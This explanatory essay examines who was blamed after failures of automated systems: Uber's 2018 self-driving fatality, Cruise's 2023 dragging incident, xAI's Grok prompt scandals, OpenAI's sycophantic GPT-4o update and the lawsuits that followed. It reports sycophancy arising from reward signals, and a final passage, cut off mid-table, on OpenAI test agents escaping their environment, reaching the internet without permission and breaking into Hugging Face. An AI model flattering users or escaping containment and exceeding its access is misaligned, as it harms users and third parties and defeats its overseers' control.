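Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own experimental driving system. Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, the car had been driving itself around a test route for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez, aged 44, in the driver's seat. She was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Herzberg, aged 49, began pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what followed.

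| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No change |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | No change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, outside the car's path | No change |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software planned to steer around it |
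| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software held off braking for one second, without an alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounded and software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, as it did repeatedly with Herzberg. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its test drivers with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

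Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited for the hazard to disappear or for the driver to act. After that second, it was programmed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash, not if it would only make the collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that without the delay, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. The car was about 73 feet from her when the delay began. Full braking from 43 mph on that road would have stopped it in about 68 feet, but brakes take a moment to reach full force.

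The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber turned off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it left Volvo's braking on.

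### What the driver was doing

A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

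The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. It started the shorter estimate from the point where the car came out of a bend, 243 feet away, because drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane while turning. If the car needed 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, the driver had the other 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to react. American highway engineers commonly allow drivers 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking. An attentive driver could probably have stopped just in time, and even slowing down might have let Herzberg get across.

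Vasquez's lawyers disputed that she was watching the show. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) argued that she was only listening to it, which Uber allowed, and that the phone playing it was on the passenger seat. They wrote that the phone by her knee was her work phone, and that Uber required her to monitor a constant stream of messages on it. If that is true, Uber required the car's only safety driver to look away from the road repeatedly.

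But this account conflicts with what Vasquez first told the NTSB. She said her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it. She later pleaded guilty, so no jury decided which phone she was looking at.

### Uber's oversight of its drivers

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to the driver, who used a tablet for the notes. This change let the company run more cars, but it left nobody else in the car to notice a hazard or a distracted driver.

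The inward-facing camera could have done part of that job if managers had regularly looked at the recordings, but they usually checked only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

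The division running the tests had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. Arizona did not make up for this, since it did not require companies to apply for permission to test or to show how they would keep drivers alert.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. It also noted extensive research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and that they get worse at it as the systems improve, because failures become too rare to hold their attention. It called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of this "automation complacency".

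Even so, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight only as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision. Visual Expert, a website run by a specialist in human perception, argues that this conclusion contradicts the board's own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The objection is partly right, because if almost anyone's attention would eventually drift in that seat, the decision to depend on one person's attention looks like the more useful cause to name. But if the operator started a television show before setting off and meant to watch it, drifting attention does not explain that choice. The NTSB called one earlier 26.5-second glance a clear case of deliberate distraction.

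After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for jaywalkers and keep track of an object's earlier positions. When Uber simulated the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The company also set up a safety department and planned a full safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division.

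### Why only the driver faced charges

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is located, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). In March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She also wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. She recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez would or should have seen that night, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019).

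Polk made this decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Maricopa's prosecutors had those findings when they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, but they brought no case against Uber. WAMC had pointed out that Polk's letter left prosecutors free to charge individual managers, but they charged none. Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates objected to charging the driver alone.

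The safety board and the prosecutors largely agreed about the facts but used them for different purposes. The NTSB was looking for anything that could be changed to prevent another crash, so it could list a software design, a staffing decision and a state's lax rules together. A prosecutor has to show that a particular defendant committed a particular crime. Uber's camera had filmed Vasquez looking away until a second before the impact. The company's failures were spread over many decisions by different people, and several were plainly legal. For example, turning off Volvo's automatic braking system broke no federal safety standard, because none required cars to have such a system.

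Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. Judge David Garbarino gave her three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Garbarino also ordered her to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

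In Arizona, endangerment carries a lighter penalty than negligent homicide but requires recklessness, which negligent homicide does not. By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez therefore formally admitted to recklessness, which a just culture does not protect and which Vaught's jury had declined to find. A plea bargain is weak evidence of what a defendant was thinking, though, because Vasquez may have wanted to avoid the risk of prison.

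Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, which allowed the company to avoid a court ruling on who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone (Fortune, 2018). The public got its explanation of the crash from the NTSB, but federal law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A year after the crash, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told NPR in an email that he would still like Uber to apologise publicly and explain what had gone wrong (NPR, via WAMC).

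### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash so that the people inside are not crushed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that human operators can play a similar role in automated systems. When the system fails, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

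One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They made serious mistakes, which much of the public discussion focused on. Elish argues that control had moved to the machine over the years while responsibility stayed with the pilots.

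Whether Vasquez fits this description depends on how much control she had. She could not put a second person back in the car, turn on Volvo's brakes while Uber's software was driving, or program that software to account for jaywalkers. The car warned her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. But she had a brake pedal, a steering wheel and a clear view of a street with working lights, and she probably had enough time to react. She mainly had to look up, which was a simpler task than the Air France pilots faced in trying to understand a confusing emergency.

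The prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road, according to NHPR. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, said that drivers must put safety first whatever technology they have. On the prosecution's view, the software's defects made Vasquez more responsible, because Uber had hired her to guard against them. Uber had banned phones, trained her for three weeks and told her to keep her hands just above the wheel.

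The job was harder than Brady's description suggests. Uber expected its drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. A driver who saw Herzberg would therefore have had to watch the car approach her, judge that it was not going to brake, and then brake in time. An ordinary motorist would have started slowing down at once. With only about 2.7 seconds available, judging whether the car would brake could have used up most of the margin. Vasquez was not paying attention, but an attentive supervisor might also have failed to brake in time.

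Albert Jaynes Morrison, one of her lawyers, told the judge that with one person in the car, it was "not a question of if but when" this would happen. According to 12News, he also said that the state, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all shared responsibility. Vasquez had more control over the car than Elish's term implies, and under Parker and Davies's conditions of foresight and control she bears real responsibility for the death. But the people who removed the second driver, switched off the backup brakes and did not watch the recordings could also foresee a distracted driver, because they had already caught 18 employees using phones. Elish's term describes their position better than hers, because her conviction largely ended the search for others who should answer for the crash.

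Reason's substitution test is also inconclusive. The 18 violations show that some of Vasquez's peers did the same, but there were too few checks to tell whether they were a small minority or most of the workforce.

### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and drove away. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The taxi's software wrongly registered a collision from the side, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The taxi drove another 20 feet or so, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

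The first impact was arguably not Cruise's fault, since another driver had caused it and few drivers could have avoided it. The case for blaming Cruise is stronger for the dragging, because a human driver would very likely have realised that someone was under the car and stayed put.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise staff met or spoke with several authorities the next day, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issued the company's permits. The staff planned to show the full video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, so the officials probably did not see all of it clearly. The staff did not mention the dragging, and the officials did not know to ask about it.

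Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA and its press statement. The press statement described how quickly the car had braked, and Cruise did not correct it after its staff learned more.

The motor vehicles department said that the video it saw on 3 October ended at the taxi's first stop, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. It received the full recording on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled the software in 950 cars.

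### The law firm's report

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the authorities, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Companies usually keep such reports confidential under legal privilege, but by then Cruise badly needed to win back its permits.

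The lawyers found that the employees who met officials on 3 October knew, or should have known, that the taxi had dragged the woman. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first impact, when they should have focused on the dragging. The lawyers also blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. In their view, Cruise had fundamentally misunderstood its duty to be open with the government and the public.

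Unlike CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, which named no person or management decision, Quinn Emanuel's report named senior executives and reconstructed who attended each meeting, what they already knew and what they left unsaid. An engineering firm, Exponent, explained the software fault in a separate technical review. Outsiders therefore learned much more about how Cruise had decided what to tell regulators than about how it had decided that a car should pull over after a crash.

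The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. This finding called for some caution because Cruise was paying the firm and faced a criminal investigation at the time. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The finding and the admission are hard to reconcile fully, although the lawyers were judging individuals and the settlement concerned the company.

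### Departures and penalties

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and another co-founder left a day later. In December, after an initial review of the collision and its own response, the company dismissed nine more people, including leaders of its legal, government affairs, commercial operations and safety teams. The next day it cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its workforce. Most of the people who lost those jobs presumably had nothing to do with the collision or the meetings.

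The official penalties came in 2024:

- California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500 over its delay in disclosing the dragging.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports and required the company to report more about its operations.
- The Justice Department settled the criminal case with a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if Cruise cooperated and improved its compliance.

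Prosecutors charged the company but no individual. The three payments to the authorities total about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt the company far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, for between $8 million and $12 million according to news reports.

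### Why the punishment fell on different people

The presence of a driver is part of the explanation, and the change in regulation is another. American law required very little of Uber in 2018. Arizona did not require a detailed safety plan, and the federal government only invited companies to submit one. The clearest legal duty in the car was Vasquez's duty to watch the road, which any driver has. By 2023, NHTSA required companies to report serious crashes involving automated vehicles, and California could suspend a permit over misleading information. Cruise's executives were responsible for meeting the company's duties under these rules.

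Just culture protects honest error but not concealment, so punishing Cruise's leaders for omitting information is consistent with it, though the lawyers found something closer to evasiveness than a plot. Nobody is known to have lost a job over the pull-over software, which could also be reasonable under this principle if its designers made an honest mistake. Uber's managers may have made honest mistakes about staffing and braking too, but no prosecutor or regulator asked them individually about this, whereas Vasquez was prosecuted for her own choices.

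Cruise's experience gives other companies a strong reason to report a collision fully, but a weaker reason to prevent one. A company could conclude that it needs better lawyers in its meetings with regulators. However, the motor vehicles department also found the cars unsafe, so Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had disclosed everything on the first day.

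## How xAI and OpenAI explained harmful chatbot changes in 2025

Regulators could demand Cruise's video and suspend its permits, but when chatbots went wrong in 2025, the public mostly had to rely on what the developer chose to publish. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, attributed three incidents involving its chatbot Grok to an employee, an unauthorised change and old instructions in its code. OpenAI admitted that, despite its own testers' doubts, it had released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Neither company identified the managers responsible. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death have since sued OpenAI, and several have also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman.

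### Grok's instruction to ignore critics of Musk

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before users type anything. In February 2025, a user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and told it to print its system prompt. The prompt included an instruction to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, eWeek reported.

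Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who ran its engineering, replied to critics on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He thought "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users read the prompt.

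Like GitLab, xAI withheld the employee's name. But GitLab asked why the mistake had been so easy to make, whereas Babuschkin offered the employee's background as an explanation. He also mentioned that code reviewers had missed the change, which is much more informative, but he did not make clear whether they had seen it before it went live. If they had looked at the line and let it through, the employee had not evaded review, and xAI needed to find out what its reviewers were checking for. If they saw it only afterward, one person could rewrite a widely used chatbot's instructions alone.

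VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI employee, asked whether people could really change the prompt without review. Javi Soto, an OpenAI engineer, accused xAI's management of scapegoating an employee, though he worked for a rival and was hardly neutral. The employee may not have suffered much beyond embarrassment, because Babuschkin also wrote that people make mistakes and that xAI loved everyone on the team.

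Babuschkin was right that an open prompt helped, since users found the line within about a week of Grok 3's release. But a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour by retraining it, which doesn't show in the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about these other controls.

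### The unauthorised change in May

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* that one user had asked about a baseball player's salary and another how often HBO had changed its name. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had repeatedly promoted similar claims.

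xAI published a statement the next day. An "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock.

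Grok also cast doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this to the same change but did not disclose who had made it or how.

A just culture would not necessarily protect this person, because deliberately getting around a review to insert a political message is not an honest mistake. Dismissal might be fair. But xAI did not tell the public whether it had disciplined anyone, or how the person had got past the review. The repairs xAI promised in May were meant to prevent roughly what had already happened in February, which suggests that managers had left a serious weakness in place.

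Because xAI kept the employee anonymous, nobody outside could check the company's story. Reporters could not ask the employee whether a manager had requested the change, or whether colleagues routinely edited the prompt without approval. Both changes suited Musk's interests or opinions, so outsiders suspected him. No published evidence shows that he ordered either one, and the employees may have guessed what he would like. If so, the cause lay partly in the company's culture, which xAI did not discuss.

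### Old instructions and the July posts

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested how to break into an X user's house and assault him, according to Jewish Insider. xAI switched Grok off on X that afternoon.

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025) looked much more like an engineering postmortem than the company's earlier statements. At about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to code that prepared posts for Grok accidentally added retired instructions to its prompt. Staff noticed the offensive replies the next morning. They tested the instructions separately and found three that were mainly responsible. These told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.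 As a result, Grok responded to threads full of hate speech with more hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours.

xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had set Grok off to check that the fault was gone, and added monitoring and checks before release. It also apologised for what it called "horrific behavior", as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Unlike in February, the company did not blame an employee.

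xAI's explanation also left out most of the human decisions. The company did not say who had written the old instructions, why they were still in the code, or who had approved the update. xAI said that it thoroughly tests any change to Grok before the change reaches X, but not whether this update had skipped those tests or passed them. CrowdStrike's analysis left a similar gap about its rule files.

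At least one relevant decision was deliberate. Over the holiday weekend before the posts, xAI changed Grok's published instructions so that it would "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). The company removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but in its explanation it blamed only the old instructions. The prompts xAI published after the apology included similar wording, with the condition that such claims be well supported, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI published no good evidence that the weekend change was harmless, though it may have had some.

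Musk first said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025). xAI, however, maintained that the model was not at fault. The two accounts are compatible if the model had learned hateful material in training and the instructions brought it out, which is roughly how Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, explained it to NPR. In that case, deleting a few lines of the instructions only partly fixed the problem.

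In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), fourteen senators and two House members asked what checks xAI had introduced after May, whether the July update had gone through the normal process, and whether anyone had seen warning signs before its release. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied to a separate letter from House members. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" that departed from xAI's "rigorous processes". In Jewish Insider's account, she reported additional testing but did not explain why those processes had failed.

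The July posts do not seem to have hurt xAI much. Within days, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X the day after the posts, but this does not show that anyone held her responsible.

Former employees have since made conflicting claims about xAI's decision-makers. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports one former employee's claim that Musk pushed to make Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship. An engineer named Kim, who is suing xAI, alleges instead that co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored Musk's direction to put safety processes in place and forced Kim out for raising concerns, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns*. These allegations concern the company's general conduct and do not establish who was responsible for any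 of the three incidents.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff had noticed a problem, and they adjusted the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

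OpenAI published two explanations that week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised better training, testing and user controls. The programmer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin". OpenAI followed it on 2 May with a longer report, which Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared to "a good outage postmortem".

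The longer report, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the fault probably arose. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several measures called reward signals, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal favoured agreeable ones. OpenAI thought that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

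The tests before release did not catch the problem:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results, but none that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Since a flattering model is likely to win approval, this test was poorly suited to finding the fault.
- Safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health.
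- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few people's unease. It went with the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research was not yet part of the release process.

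### Who decided to release it

Unlike CrowdStrike and xAI, OpenAI disclosed that people with the power to stop the release had heard a warning and gone ahead.

But the report attributes the decision only to "we" and lists its author as "OpenAI". OpenAI identified the people who raised doubts as expert testers but did not give the job titles of the people who overruled them. They could have been product managers, a safety committee or Altman himself. OpenAI also did not say whether the testers could appeal, whether anyone argued for a delay, or whether a deadline or competition influenced the choice.

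Naming the role would have been enough to show who had the authority to release a model and whether that person still had it, while identifying a product manager by name might have achieved little besides online abuse. Under Parker and Davies's conditions of foresight and control, whoever approved the update bears some responsibility, because they had received a warning, though a vague one, and could have waited. That would not make them reckless, since they had favourable results from several tests and no clear statement of the danger.

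OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. None of these promises came with a deadline or a named owner, and outsiders could easily check only the announcements. The rule about stopping releases is potentially the strongest remedy because it lets testers' concerns override good trial results, but it works only if the people in charge are willing to use it.

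OpenAI's report contains no estimate of how many people took bad advice from the model during those few days and no offer to help them, although the company also wrote that it had only recently recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. An estimate and an offer of help may have seemed unnecessary because OpenAI reversed the fault within a week.

### Raine v. OpenAI

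Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, about two weeks before the update. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them, according to *Raine v. OpenAI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They also say that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to cut off conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

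The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, under which a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings, and they base two negligence claims on the same arguments. The other three claims concern unfair business practices, wrongful death, and losses that Adam could have sued for.

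The defendants include Altman and three OpenAI companies. The complaint also lists ten employees and ten investors as "John Does", whom the family could name later. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, internal documents may identify decision-makers whom OpenAI's published reports do not. The Raines would still have to connect Altman's own conduct to their son's death to show that he was personally at fault.

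In its defence, filed in November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history showed that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

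Both points could matter to a jury. If Adam was already at high risk, it is harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But the number of referrals can also support his parents' case, because it implies that a conversation could return to suicide repeatedly without the system stopping it. No court had decided between the two sides' readings in any ruling reported up to August 2026.

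### The suits that followed

On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered California courts to handle 13 cases against OpenAI and Altman together, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). He paused them until a trial judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that by July there were about two dozen cases, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman chose the lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

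One group of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Courthouse News, the executor of Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions that people were conspiring against him, and that OpenAI and Altman are liable for Soelberg's actions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related case in April 2026. Seeborg ruled only that the case could run alongside the state proceedings and did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

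Courts can act before they decide who is at fault. Also in April, after a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order gave her some protection while the case continued, which a postmortem or later payment could not have done.

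OpenAI's defence varies by case. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their daughter stop taking her epilepsy medicine before she died, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

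### Published admissions as evidence

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, joining Florida, which had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. The states also present the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

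The Raines' lawyers have also drawn attention to the sycophancy reports. An article on the website of their firm, Edelson, points out that OpenAI explained its reversal less than three weeks after Adam died. The April update came out after his death, so it cannot have caused it. The reports are more useful to the family as evidence about OpenAI's release process, since they show that the company had discussed sycophancy for some time without testing for it.

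In their lawsuits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They point to its age ratings and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Reassuring statements can therefore be at least as dangerous in court as frank ones, and a company that promptly admits a weakness is less exposed to the charge of having hidden it.

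### Whether the lawsuits changed what OpenAI published

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most". It listed safeguards the company hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and how easily users can reach emergency services. Given the timing, the death or the prospect of a lawsuit likely had some influence on the post. But OpenAI had already promised in May to take greater care with personal advice, so it may have been working on these changes anyway.

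The tone of OpenAI's explanations changed. In May it told the public about a bad decision it had made and the warnings that came before it. In November it told a court that ChatGPT had not caused a boy's death, and emphasised his earlier suicidal thoughts. A company defending itself against a claim for damages can be expected to write this way, but the most detailed explanation that the boy's parents, the Raines, are known to have received from OpenAI was an argument that it was not responsible.

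The two documents are not quite comparable, because the May report concerned a single update that OpenAI had already withdrawn, while the November filing concerned one boy's private conversations over several months and a disputed cause of death. Although OpenAI could not properly have published a teenager's chats in a postmortem, it could have explained in general terms why ChatGPT continues such conversations after referring someone to help, who chose that design, and what alternatives it had rejected. If OpenAI has written that analysis internally, legal privilege may keep the families from seeing it.

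OpenAI also disclosed damaging facts about the Hugging Face incident in 2026, when it already faced more than a dozen of these suits, so litigation had not stopped all of its frank reporting. Litigation may discourage such reporting only about the harms that people are suing over.

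## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents copied private code and a limited amount of data, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Some OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI disclosed more about how those staff responded than CrowdStrike or xAI had disclosed about their own staff.

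### What staff saw before the breach

Most of the report concerns the agents. The table pieces together what people at OpenAI saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not disclosed this |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to a test of the agents' hacking ability | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
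| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and fixed the weakness they had found |
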